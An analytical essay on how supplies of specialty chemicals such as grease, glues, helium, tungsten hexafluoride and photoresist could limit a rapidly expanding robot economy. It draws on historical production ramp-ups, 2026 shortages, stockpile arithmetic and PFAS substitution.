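The grease percentages are based on a world output of just over 2.5 billion pounds (1.1 million tonnes) a year, from Coe's *NLGI Lubricating Grease Production Survey Report* (2023). True output may be higher, because participation is voluntary and the survey's statistician believes only about half of the world's grease plants take part, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Global Grease Production Hits Decade of Decline*. World epoxy resin output is roughly 3 to 4 million tonnes a year.

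Building ten million robots and maintaining ten million others would take 27,000 tonnes of grease a year, the output of eighteen vessels like the one described earlier. That demand would have to double more than five times to match today's world output. Since grease production has been falling for a decade, some factories probably have idle vessels.

### Special grades

Few greases suit a precision gear, which these totals don't show. The ABB arm uses one grade, Harmonic Grease 4B No.2, in all six joints. *Notes on Grease Replenishment/Exchange Procedures*, a manual for Motoman arms from another robot maker, Yaskawa, specifies the same grade for a wrist gear. Harmonic Drive sells only five varieties of grease, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Harmonic Drive LLC* (2020).

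If one such grade had to supply all 27,000 tonnes, its maker could hire ordinary grease factories to make it. The additives might be harder to get. If an additive made up 1% of the grease, 270 tonnes of it would be needed a year, about one and a half times the US market for the median reported chemical. If only one plant makes that additive, expanding the plant could take as long as expanding any other small process plant.

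Vacuum equipment needs even more specialized products. In a chipmaking machine, vapour from ordinary grease could settle on the wafers. Agilent lists vacuum greases and sealants with vapour pressures between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹¹ torr at 20 °C (normal air pressure is 760 torr). Machines need little of these greases, though. If ten thousand new machines each took 100 grams, the total would be one tonne, which a producer could make in small vessels. Proving that a new grease doesn't contaminate wafers would probably take longer than making it.

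### How long qualification takes

Engine oil has the best public record of qualification times, because the American Petroleum Institute (API) licenses oils under published categories. The table covers two new categories, a smaller upgrade and an emergency procedure.

| Case | Time taken | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| GF-6, for cars | 2011 to May 2020 | Seven new or replacement engine tests |
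| PC-12, for diesel trucks | March 2021 to January 2027 | New limits, a one-year trial period and a one-year wait |
| SN Plus, for turbocharged cars | September 2017 to May 2018 | One added test |
| Emergency licence for a substitute ingredient | About two weeks' review; tests within 180 days | Evidence that performance stays the same |

GF-6 was due in January 2015, but the new tests were not ready, according to Lubrizol's *ILSAC GF-6 Timeline*. Infineum blames the delay on repeated changes to engine parts, shifts in test severity and the difficulty of writing the procedures. It spent over $100 million on its GF-6 products (Fuels & Lubes' *Infineum estimates over USD100 million invested in ILSAC GF-6*). SN Plus, by contrast, took eight months, according to STLE's *Countdown to GF-6*.

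Engine makers requested PC-12, a diesel engine oil category, as ForConstructionPros' *API Approves Development of PC-12 Diesel Engine Oil Category* (2021) describes. API members approved it in December 2025, according to Infineum's *PC-12 moving forward*, but companies could not license oils for another year. Shell's *The PC-12 Timeline* explains that the wait gives companies time to finish testing, because engine tests are in high demand. More test engines would presumably shorten the wait.

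Committees needed years for GF-6 and PC-12 because they had to design tests and agree on limits. A robot maker approving a second source of the same grease already has its tests, so API's emergency licences are a closer comparison. API began offering them in March 2026, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *API Activates Emergency Licensing Amid Global Base Oil Crisis*. The licences let a company sell the modified oil while the tests are still running, provided it first submits data on the substitute.

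Customers do not have to be so flexible. General Motors refused to relax its oil standard, though it offered to review alternatives faster, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *GM Rebuffs ILMA Plea for Dexos Wiggle Room*. Many affected blenders held only about a month's stock. Valvoline decided to remove the GM approval from the labels of some bulk oils but still considered them suitable for most cars (Lubes'n'Greases' *Valvoline Cuts Dexos Claim from Synthetic Oils*).

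### Accelerated ageing

A new glue may have to last ten years. Engineers can shorten the test by heating the glue, and if one reaction causes the ageing, the Arrhenius equation gives the speed-up:

speed-up = exp[(*E*/*R*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *E* is the activation energy (the energy barrier of the reaction), *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *T*₁ is the temperature in service and *T*₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvins. If a motor runs at 60 °C and the test is at 100 °C, *T*₁ is 333 K and *T*₂ is 373 K. With an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, the material ages about 22 times faster in the test, so the test reproduces ten years of aging in about five and a half months.

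| Activation energy (kJ/mol) | Speed-up | Test time for ten years of service |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 12 months |
| 80 | 22 | 5.4 months |
| 100 | 48 | 2.5 months |

If an engineer assumes an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol and the true value is 60 kJ/mol, the 5.4-month test represents only 4.6 years of service. Engineers measure the activation energy by ageing samples at three or more temperatures and comparing how long they last. The coolest samples take the longest to fail.

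The method can also mislead if heat changes how the material fails:

- An epoxy that cured at room temperature may soften below 100 °C, so the test measures a different kind of material.
- A hot oven dries the sample, but in service moisture may be what weakens the bond.
- A second reaction may have a lower activation energy. At 40 kJ/mol it runs only 4.7 times faster in the test, so after 5.4 months it has done just over two years' worth of damage.
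- In a thick sample, oxygen may react near the surface before it can reach the middle. The inside then looks healthier than it would after years at 60 °C.

Speeding up gear tests causes a similar problem. A test rig running at 3,000 turns a minute reaches Yamaha's grease-change interval of 150 million turns in about five weeks, instead of fifteen at 1,000 turns a minute. But faster motion usually drags more oil between the teeth and thickens the film that separates them, so the test can miss wear that happens when a robot moves slowly or keeps stopping and starting.

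### Skipping tests in a fast-growing economy

If output doubles every year, making the whole economy wait 5.4 months for a test would lower its output at every later date by 27%. Using an unproven grease or glue and accepting more failures might therefore be better than waiting. In STLE's discussion of the 2026 shortage, the consultant Neil Canter advised blenders to revive older formulas because "something slightly less optimal is better than nothing."

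Fast growth strengthens this argument because most of the robots would be new. If production has been doubling every year, the share of all robots built so far that are more than *a* years old is 2^(−*a*). The next table shows how many would have failed if every robot had a fault that stopped it at a certain age.

| Age at failure | Share of all robots built that have failed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% |
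| 1 year | 50% |
| 3 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 0.1% |

Glue failures after ten years would hardly matter to such an economy, but failures after six months would be disastrous, especially since broken robots can't build new ones. Robot makers could therefore test for three years of service instead of ten. With a 22-fold speed-up, this test would take about seven weeks.

Some faults have nothing to do with age. If a grease becomes too stiff in the cold, every outdoor robot that uses it could stop on the same winter night. The test for this takes about a day, so skipping it would save almost no time.

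The repair may also fail. General Motors recalled trucks and SUVs from model years 2021 to 2024 because their 6.2-litre engines could fail on the road (General Motors' *L87 Engine Loss of Propulsion* (2026)). US regulators then asked about reports that engines had failed after the recall repair (General Motors 2026). The company traced the original fault to crankshafts and connecting rods, so better oil tests would not have prevented it. But the case shows how one defect can spread through several years of production before anyone fixes it.

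Robot makers can reduce the delay and the risk by starting production while the long test runs. If all new robots used the untested glue for those 5.4 months, 27% of the fleet would contain it when the result arrived, compared with about 7% if only a quarter of new robots used it. A bad result would be much easier to correct for grease, which owners replace anyway, than for glue inside a rotor, where the repair may require a new motor.

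## How fast output has grown in practice

With a proven design and robot crews, a firm might open a copy of an existing chemical plant in about a year. Nobody has tried this, but producers with human crews have increased output of some chemicals very quickly. Two large industries, both mostly Chinese, recently doubled their output every 21 or 22 months. Two American wartime industries started from almost nothing and doubled theirs every few months. In 2026, however, producers of several gases and liquids for chipmaking were slow to increase output even though prices rose.

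### Four fast expansions

| Product | Output at start | Output at end | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, United States | 13 kg (1943) | 4.1 tonnes (1945) | 320 times in 2 years | 3 months |
| Synthetic rubber, United States | 8,500 tonnes (1941) | 775,000 tonnes (1944) | 91 times in 3 years | 5.5 months |
| Lithium hexafluorophosphate, world | 40,000 tonnes (2020) | 200,000 tonnes (2024) | 5 times in 4 years | 21 months |
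| Polysilicon, China | 390,000 tonnes (2020) | 1.82 million tonnes (2024) | 4.7 times in 4 years | 22 months |

The doubling times are averages over each period. The figures for polysilicon and lithium hexafluorophosphate, a battery salt, are rounded industry estimates. Wartime penicillin output was recorded in medical units of 0.6 micrograms each.

### Rubber and penicillin in the Second World War

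In early 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government spent about $700 million on some 50 synthetic rubber plants, which private companies built and ran. Most of the synthetic rubber was made from butadiene and styrene by a method that German chemists had developed around 1930. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which held the American rights, agreed with four tyre makers in December 1941 to share patents and research results. By the following March they had settled on one recipe for every plant.

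Output grew 2.7-fold in 1942, when most of the plants were still under construction, then tenfold in 1943, 3.3-fold in 1944 and only 8% in 1945. A standard production unit could make 30,000 tons a year, about three and a half times what the whole country had made in 1941, so the first few plants were bound to make output grow very fast.

Butadiene was the main obstacle. The oil refineries that could supply it were also making aviation fuel, and the new petroleum-based plants opened late. So in 1943 most butadiene came from grain alcohol, which cost more but was available.

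Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, compare rubber with other products that governments suddenly needed in large quantities. The table gives each product's growth rate and the corresponding doubling time.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
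| US fighter planes | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and European artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Rubber output therefore grew as fast as tank output, even though rubber makers had to build process plants while tank makers could convert car factories. But Denain and Rivière point out that rubber production took four years to build up from near zero, even with huge government spending.

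One estimate, based on the most comparable cases, is that a sudden rise in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor (one year's output divided by the previous year's) by 1.4 to 2.2. Rubber, at 4.65, is far above that range. If a specialty chemical that now grows 5% a year responded within the range, its output would multiply by 1.47 to 2.31 each year, doubling every 10 to 22 months. This is only a rough guide, because most of the cases are weapons and the estimate assumes ordinary human engineers and workers.

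Penicillin output grew even faster, mainly because the process improved. Early producers grew the mould in bottles and obtained very little of the drug. By 1945 about twenty companies were involved, and the leading ones used much more productive strains in stirred tanks holding tens of thousands of litres. Penicillin is a rare example of a new process that reached commercial scale within about two years. Several companies tried different methods at once, so the programme did not depend on any one method.

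The whole country made only about 4 tonnes in 1945, though, while the median chemical in today's US reporting data has a market of 178 tonnes. A robot economy may typically need to expand output of its rarest additives from kilograms to tonnes, and a few vessels can be enough for that.

Rubber output fell by about half between 1945 and 1949, after natural rubber became available again.

### Polysilicon and battery salt since 2020

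China already made about three-quarters of the world's polysilicon in 2020. Its companies had bought foreign designs and equipment in the 2000s and then learned to build the reactors themselves. When solar demand rose sharply, they could hire contractors who had just finished similar plants. Local governments offered land and cheap electricity, and banks lent freely.

Even so, polysilicon held the solar industry back for a time. Companies can build a solar panel assembly plant in less than a year, whereas Daqo's fast polysilicon project in Baotou took 18 months. Between mid-2020 and 2022, the price of polysilicon rose about fivefold. Solar installations worldwide grew by about 20% in 2021 and 40% in 2022. In 2023, after many of the new polysilicon plants had opened, they grew by almost 90%. Chinese energy policy and other factors also helped in 2023, but the timing suggests that a shortage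 of one purified material delayed a much larger industry by a year or two without stopping its growth.

Polysilicon output doubled every 16 months, on average, between 2021 and 2023. Growth then slowed because buyers had enough. China's capacity rose from under half a million tonnes a year at the end of 2020 to over 3 million at the end of 2024, doubling roughly every 17 months, but much of that capacity stood idle. When Daqo's Baotou plant reached full capacity in June 2023, the price of polysilicon was already more than 60% below its peak. The price later fell below most producers' costs, and Chinese output dropped by about a quarter in 2025.

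Lithium hexafluorophosphate has a similar history. This salt, dissolved in a mixture of solvents, carries lithium ions between the two sides of a battery. Producers react phosphorus pentachloride with hydrogen fluoride to make phosphorus pentafluoride gas, then pass the gas into a solution of lithium fluoride in liquid hydrogen fluoride, from which the salt crystallizes. Even a little moisture breaks the salt down and releases hydrogen fluoride, a very poisonous acid that damages batteries, so the plant has to keep everything dry.

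Japanese companies dominated the market until Chinese fluorine producers mastered the process around 2010. The Chinese producers already made hydrogen fluoride and knew how to handle it safely. By 2020 they had ten years of experience, and world output more than tripled in the next two years, doubling about every 14 months.

The price of the salt rose from about 70,000 yuan a tonne in mid-2020 to nearly 600,000 in early 2022, then fell by almost 90% by the end of 2023 and was around 50,000 in mid-2025. Many producers had stopped expanding or closed during the glut, so supply was short when demand for large storage batteries grew, and the price more than tripled by the end of 2025.

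Robots would add little to demand for the salt at first. A battery needs about 150 grams of it per kilowatt-hour, so a humanoid with a 2 kWh battery would need 300 grams. Ten million humanoids would need 3,000 tonnes, or 1.5% of world output in 2024.

### Small starting points and missing failures

These four cases are successes, and such tables seldom include industries that tried to grow and failed. In 2023 REC Silicon restarted an idle polysilicon plant in Moses Lake, Washington. The plant had a customer, and the US government was subsidizing solar manufacturing. But the polysilicon was not pure enough to pass the customer's final test, and the company closed the plant about a year later.

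TNT production has also been slow to grow. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US army wanted far more artillery shells, but it didn't award the $435 million contract for a new TNT plant until November 2024. The plant should open in 2028. The chemistry is more than 150 years old and the government is paying, so the delay comes mostly from decisions, permits and construction.

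Growth rates depend heavily on the starting point. A polysilicon plant that makes 100,000 tonnes a year would have added 26% to Chinese output in 2020 but only 5% in 2024. Denain and Rivière make a similar point about robots. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but companies made only about 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because production doubles every ten months from a larger base. For products that already sell in large amounts, the doubling times of 21 and 22 months in the two recent cases are therefore better evidence than the wartime figures.

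Even those two cases don't show that output of thousands of products can grow that fast at the same time. Chinese companies added about 2.7 million tonnes of polysilicon capacity in four years. At Daqo's cost of $13,000 per tonne, that is about $35 billion, or $9 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of all investment in China. The industry could hire welders and engineers from the rest of the economy and order compressors from firms that had other customers, but a thousand industries of that size could not all have done so at once.

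Most specialty chemicals, however, need much less capital than polysilicon. A thousand plants that each cost $115 million, like the first phase of Afton's additive plant in Singapore, would cost $115 billion. Today, finding a thousand teams that know the processes would be harder than raising that money. AI systems could do much of the teams' work, but only for processes whose owners let them learn from working plants.

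### Helium in 2026

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and to test equipment for leaks. An executive at the American chipmaker Polar said that about 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use it (quoted in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*, 2026, on the Chinese financial site 中财网).

Most of the world's helium is a by-product of natural gas. A liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant cools the gas to about −160 °C, which liquefies the methane but not the helium, so the plant can collect helium from the gas that remains. Qatar's gas contains only about 0.04% helium, but the country processes so much gas that it supplied about 30% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

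QatarEnergy suspended LNG production after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28 and a drone hit QatarEnergy's Ras Laffan complex, according to Ammon News' *Qatar to resume normal liquefied natural gas production 'within a few weeks'* (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for Qatar's exports. Other producers would have had to raise their output by 43% to replace all of Qatar's helium. An economy that doubled every year would need the same increase about every six months.

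High prices did not bring nearly that large an increase. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026) reported that the spot price had tripled by October. Helium was then trading at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. But a thousand cubic feet of Qatari gas contains at most 0.4 cubic feet of helium, worth 24 to 48 cents at those prices. The gas itself usually sells for around $10 as LNG, so the helium gives a gas company little reason to process more gas.

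Buyers in Asia turned to the United States instead, according to Yu (2026), in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*. US helium exports rose 70% after the war began, according to 中财网. Output may have risen less, because exporters can also sell helium from storage or helium that American customers would otherwise have bought. Some suppliers were drawing on reserves in underground caverns, and American users began to run short too. The US government could no longer help from its own stockpile, because it had finished selling the stockpile system to the gas company Messer in 2024, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

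Governments made the shortage worse for some buyers. Russia, another large producer, restricted exports in April to protect its own users. China banned exports in July, but this probably removed little helium from the world market because China normally imports most of its supply.

Qatar's recovery took longer than its leaders expected. In June a person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the undamaged units could reach full output within a month (*QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). A week later the prime minister promised normal production "within a few weeks". By October Qatar had restarted only part of its helium and LNG production, and far fewer ships were passing through the strait than before the war. In November Marketplace still described the whole Qatari share as lost to buyers, so little of the restarted output had probably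 reached them.

The damaged units will take much longer. They should restart by mid-2029, ahead of schedule, according to The National's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026). An operator can restart an intact process plant in weeks, but repairing a damaged one can take over three years, twice as long as Daqo needed to build a new plant. Only a few firms make the very large heat exchangers that LNG units contain, and working beside a war zone presumably adds to the delay.

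New supply is also slow to arrive elsewhere. Wyoming produces about a fifth of the world's helium, most of it at one plant, and Blue Spruce Operating plans to build another plant in the state.

Chip factories seem to have kept running despite the helium shortage. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. One of Polar's three suppliers had restricted its deliveries. The Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix said early in the war that it had enough stock and several sources. Chipmakers can outbid most other users because they need so little helium for each chip.

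### Tungsten hexafluoride

Tungsten hexafluoride is a gas that chipmakers use to fill tiny holes with tungsten metal, which carries current between the layers of a chip. Memory chips now have hundreds of layers, and each additional layer needs more of it. Producers make the gas by reacting tungsten powder with fluorine and distilling the product.

The price of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) rose rapidly in mid-2026 after supply from Japan was disrupted, according to *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026). Demand from makers of AI and memory chips was already growing. Liang reports that the industry had low stocks and would add little capacity in the short term.

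Tungsten ore is not scarce. Mines produce about 80,000 tonnes of tungsten a year, while chipmakers use at most several thousand tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride, which is 62% tungsten by weight. But China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten and has required export licences for several tungsten products since February 2025. To make more of the gas, producers in Japan and Korea therefore have to obtain the metal as well as build new plants.

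Building those plants involves the usual waits, and fluorine adds more. Fluorine attacks most materials, so crews have to clean the grease out of every pipe and then expose the pipe to dilute fluorine until a protective film forms. Robots could do this work more safely than people, but the film would still take time to form.

### Photoresist

Five companies have about 85% of the world market for photoresist. Four of them are Japanese, according to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm in Taiwan.

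The Iran war affected photoresist through the solvents it contains. Japan gets over 40% of its naphtha, a light oil, from the Middle East. Chemical plants crack naphtha to make propylene, convert the propylene into propylene oxide, and use that to make the solvents PGME and PGMEA. In April, Japanese photoresist producers warned Korean customers of possible shortages, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026).

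Korea and China also make these ordinary solvents, so photoresist makers could have bought them there. But if a photoresist maker changes a raw material, Samsung and SK Hynix have to approve the product again, which usually takes about a year and can take longer for the most advanced chips. This approval would have taken longer than finding a new supplier. Chipmakers had enough stock to last between several weeks and a few months.

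JSR, one of the Japanese producers, later needed about four months to deliver photoresist instead of three, according to *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月* (东方财富网, December 1, 2026). The article, a report from the news agency Cailian, attributes the figure to TrendForce and adds that the wait could get longer in 2027. If the extra month is all queueing, JSR's customers have ordered one month's output more than it could supply, which is a moderate shortfall.

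Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months* that customers of Qnity, the electronics materials company DuPont spun off in 2025, now order up to six months ahead. If demand doubled every year, it would grow 41% in those six months.

Japanese producers also raised prices together in September. Photoresist accounts for only about 1% of costs at one Chinese chipmaker, according to 钛媒体's *海外光刻胶涨价潮起，国产验证周期从1-2年缩至6-12月*. If the price doubled, its costs would rise by about 1%, so it could easily afford spare capacity.

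The price rises made Chinese chipmakers more willing to test local products. A Chinese photoresist producer told 钛媒体 that basic approval now takes 6 to 12 months instead of one to two years, because chip factories offer many more chances to test. The producer has an interest in this market, but its account suggests that much of the usual delay comes from waiting for customers to make time for tests. Chinese producers still supply less than 5% of their home market for the more advanced types of photoresist, according to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*.

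Producers are adding plants near their customers. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo plans to spend 20 billion yen on one in South Korea, according to TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025), and JSR is building its first in Taiwan. Each plant will need customer approval before it can ease the shortage.

### Causes a robot economy would share

| Cause of slow supply | Recent examples | Would a robot economy share it? |
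|---|---|---|
| Too few plants | Tungsten hexafluoride; polysilicon in 2021–22 | Yes, but it could build faster |
| Missing feedstock | Solvents for photoresist | Only if some industries lag behind others |
| By-product supply | Helium, germanium | Yes, if the main product grows more slowly |
| Export controls | Germanium, yttrium, tungsten | Depends on governments |
| Customer approval | Photoresist | Yes, in a shorter form |
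| Doubt that demand will last | Battery salt in 2024–25 | Much less |

Export controls caused the longest wait. Some lasers that cut and drill chip materials use germanium lenses, most of which come from Japan. In January 2026 China, which supplied 68.6% of the world's germanium in 2025, banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. Buyers who used to wait up to about a year for the lenses now wait three to four years, according to *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026). The Japanese lens maker started 2026 with about a year's stock of germanium and had nearly used it up by December. Japan's imports of Chinese yttrium, which protects the inside of chipmaking machines, fell by over 90% in the first nine months of 2026.

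A robot economy within one country, or a group of friendly ones, would face such controls if it depended on a rival. It could build its own yttrium refineries, since other countries have the ore. Germanium is harder because it comes from coal ash or as a by-product of zinc smelting, so a country needs enough coal or zinc as well as a refinery.

Helium would run short if a growing economy got its additional energy from solar panels instead of gas. If chip output doubled every year while gas output stayed the same, chipmakers could buy helium from other users for a time, but would then have to recycle it or pay for wells drilled mainly for helium. Some underground gas is several per cent helium, over a hundred times the concentration in Qatar's gas, so such wells can pay for themselves without selling any natural gas. Drilling them is ordinary construction work once explorers have found the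 gas.

A war caused the 2026 solvent shortage. Balanced growth would not cause the same problem, because naphtha crackers would expand along with photoresist plants. But a small delay in one feedstock would delay every product made from it. The solvents PGME and PGMEA, for example, go into photoresists and also into the thinners, coatings and temporary adhesives that chipmakers use.

If demand doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of 2 to 4 during an approval that takes one to two years, and by a factor of 1.4 to 2 during one that takes 6 to 12 months. Approval could probably be faster still if AI systems prepared the samples and chip factories reserved machines for the tests, but a test wafer takes two or three months to go through all the steps of an advanced process.

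Doubt about demand matters most for producers that lost money in an earlier glut. A plant might cost $100 million, take two years to build and earn $50 million a year while its product is scarce. If the owner expects the shortage to end in three years, the plant would earn back only half its cost, so the owner won't build it. In an economy that doubles every year, demand would be four times as high when the plant opened and eight times as high a year later, so the owner would have much less reason to fear a glut.

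But the owner has to believe in that growth before it happens, and orders for the next six months do not justify a plant that takes two years to build. Customers could reduce this risk by signing contracts for several years or paying for the plant themselves. In 1942 the US government paid for synthetic rubber plants, so the companies that ran them did not have to worry about natural rubber coming back.

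## Stockpiles, substitutes and simpler designs

A firm that cannot get a new chemical plant in time can draw on stocks, switch to another material, redesign its machines to need fewer kinds of input, or recycle what it has already used. A stock of about five months' worth of a material is enough to cover the year it might take to build a copy of a plant. Substitutes can be ready within a year if they fit existing equipment, but recycling adds little while output doubles every year.

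### How long a stockpile lasts

Suppose that use starts at today's rate and doubles every year. After *T* years, total use equals (2^*T* − 1) / 0.693 years of use at today's rate. A stock worth *S* years of today's use therefore lasts

*T* = log₂(1 + 0.693*S*)

| Stock (years of today's use) | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 months |
| 1 | 9 months |
| 10 | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 6.1 years |

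Growth hardly shortens the life of a small stock, but a stock that would last ten years at the starting rate of use runs out in three. A stock ten times larger lasts only about three years longer.

These figures assume that nobody makes any more of the material. If today's plants keep running at their present rate, the stock only has to cover the growth in demand until new plants open:

| Time until new plants open | Stock needed (years of today's use) |
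|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.44 |
| 2 years | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 7.1 |

Building a plant in one year instead of three therefore cuts the stock needed by a factor of 16, from 7.1 years' worth to 0.44. A producer with 20% more capacity than it needs would take 35 years to set aside the larger stock, but just over two years to set aside the smaller one.

Companies usually hold less than this. In March 2022 a Belgian government order stopped a 3M plant that made most of the world's supply of a coolant used to keep wafers at a steady temperature during etching. Chipmakers had enough for one to three months, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Coolant shortage will hit chips and data centers*. 3M got permission to reopen in June but needed several more weeks to restart. Korean chipmakers used their stocks while they looked for other suppliers, and few people expected chip production to stop immediately,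 according to Asia Business Daily's *3M Belgium Halts Coolant Production*.

### Which products keep

The shelf lives of the first three products in the next table are typical for the industry. The photoresist figure comes from the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFOS and PFOA Conversion to Short-Chain PFAS-Containing Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023). The last column shows how much of a fresh stock users would consume before it expired if use doubled every year.

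| Product | Shelf life | What spoils it | Largest useful stock (years of today's use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron oxide catalyst for ammonia, in sealed drums | 10 years or more | Damp and breakage | No practical limit |
| Grease | About 5 years | Oil separates from the thickener or oxidizes | 45 |
| Two-part epoxy | 1 to 2 years | Fillers settle; moisture gets in | 1.4 to 4.3 |
| Photoresist | As little as 9 to 12 months | Ingredients slowly react, even when cold | 1.0 to 1.4 |

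Even photoresist keeps long enough to cover a one-year wait for a new plant. The producer would have to sell the oldest bottles first, so customers would always receive photoresist several months old.

Producers can often store an ingredient for longer than the finished mixture. For example, the acid generator in a photoresist usually keeps better as a dry powder than in the finished photoresist. It typically makes up less than 2% of the photoresist's weight, so one tonne is enough for at least 50 tonnes of photoresist.

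### Replacing 3M's fluorinated chemicals

In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a PFAS chemical. Photoresist makers used PFOS and the related chemical PFOA in acid generators, in additives that help the resist spread evenly, and in coatings that reduce reflections. They had to stockpile PFOS or find a substitute.

The chip industry took over 20 years to replace PFOS and PFOA. It had eliminated PFOS by 2016, according to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, and EMSNow reports that it announced the end of PFOA in 2024. The replacements were mostly PFAS with shorter carbon chains, which chemists already knew could produce a strong enough acid.

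Each chipmaker had to replace about 18 chemicals, at an average total cost of $60 million. Approval took about 9 months for six of them, 15 months for eleven and 24 months for the hardest one. Each chemical was used in about five production lines with some 40 products each, so a company needed more than 3,000 approvals.

Testing explains only part of the 20 years. Regulators exempted chipmaking from the early bans, so companies had little reason to hurry and did not commit to giving up PFOA until 2018. A new anti-reflective coating released in 2004 performed better than the old ones and needed almost no changes to the process, but the old coatings stayed on sale for more than five years afterward. If a chipmaker had tested all 18 replacements at once, approving them would have taken at least two years, the time needed for the slowest one. It could have taken longer because a change in one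 step can upset later steps.

A replacement that works in one process can also fail in another. Camphorsulfonate, a fluorine-free acid generator, worked in photoresists for light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres but was useless in those for 193 nanometres, which print finer patterns.

In December 2022, 3M (2022) announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, and it did so on schedule, according to 3M's *Operations and innovation*. The company had about 90% of the market for etching coolant. Its customers could buy a similar liquid from another supplier as a drop-in replacement, or switch to a coolant without PFAS.

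Buying a similar liquid was fairly quick. The Elec reported that after the Belgian plant stopped in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix chose a new Chinese supplier and expected to finish testing its coolant within the year because the material was not new. Hsiao reports in *China fills PFAS-based coolant supply gap in South Korea's chip sector* that three Chinese companies, Juhua, ChemPacific and Noah Fluorochemical, were later supplying the two chipmakers.

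Doing without PFAS is much harder. In the most demanding etching, the coolant has to flow at −80 °C, stay liquid up to 135 °C, conduct almost no electricity and hold the temperature to within 0.1 °C. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Heat Transfer Fluids Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) compares the options:

| Coolant | Stops flowing at | Boils at | Performance lost |
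|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated liquid | −100 °C | 135 °C | None |
| Synthetic hydrocarbon oil | −81 °C | 181 °C | Too thick when cold; flammable; contaminates chips |
| Silicone oil | −100 °C | 260 °C | Too thick when cold; flammable; a few spilled drops can ruin chips |
| Glycol and water | −35 °C | 107 °C | Temperature range too narrow; conducts more electricity as it ages |

Changing the coolant can force other changes. A factory that used ammonia in its chillers, for example, would often have to put them in a separate building because ammonia is toxic. The longer pipes would make it harder to keep the temperature steady.

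The consortium estimates how long it takes to get a PFAS-free coolant into mass production:

- If an existing alternative works in the same equipment, three to four years.
- If the equipment or process has to change, three to more than ten years.
- If chemists have to invent a new material, five to more than 25 years, with no guarantee of success.

The consortium includes makers and users of PFAS, who have an interest in showing that replacement is difficult. Its verdict on silicone oil may be too strict for some machines, because The Elec reported that Samsung and SK Hynix bought a whole batch of silicone coolant from the Belgian company Solvay. They may have wanted it for less sensitive equipment.

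3M's own products also show that PFAS are far easier to replace in some uses than in others. In three years the company removed them from almost 7,000 products, mostly abrasives and tapes, but it still makes about 14,000 that contain them, according to ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026). Other producers are expanding. Japan's Daikin plans to triple its PFAS capacity to meet demand from chipmakers, according to Hong's *Data centers are swapping water for forever chemicals to keep AI cool* (2026). Chipmakers have therefore mostly changed suppliers rather than stopped using PFAS.

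Drop-in replacements help when one plant or company fails, but they do not reduce the total amount the world has to make. A different material can, if it comes from plants with spare capacity. As with untested glue, using a worse material may set the economy back less than waiting for a better one. If an economy that would otherwise double each year grew 10% more slowly for two years because of a worse material, it would end up 13% smaller than it would have been, while two years without growth would leave it 75% smaller.

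### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

Designers can also try to make each machine need fewer kinds of material. The usual measure is closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a self-copying factory can make. *Are self-replicating machines feasible* explains that for full closure, the factory must make every part of itself and all the tools for making those parts.

Partial closure can be valuable. If a 100-tonne factory makes 95% of its own mass, each copy needs 5 tonnes from outside, so an outside supply of 500 tonnes a year is enough for 100 copies a year. At 99.5% closure, the same supply is enough for 1,000 copies a year, which allows 3.3 more doublings.

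A 1980 NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The factory would grow from a 100-ton "seed" sent from Earth (Freitas 1981), and the seed was meant to copy itself in a year.

The study's appendix on chemistry, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, starts from the 84 elements that industry commonly uses. Many are so rare in lunar soil that a factory needing all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The team looked for the shortest list that would work. It began with the materials for structures, electronics and magnets, then added the chemicals needed to make them, then whatever was needed to make those, until the list stopped growing. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other process chemicals.

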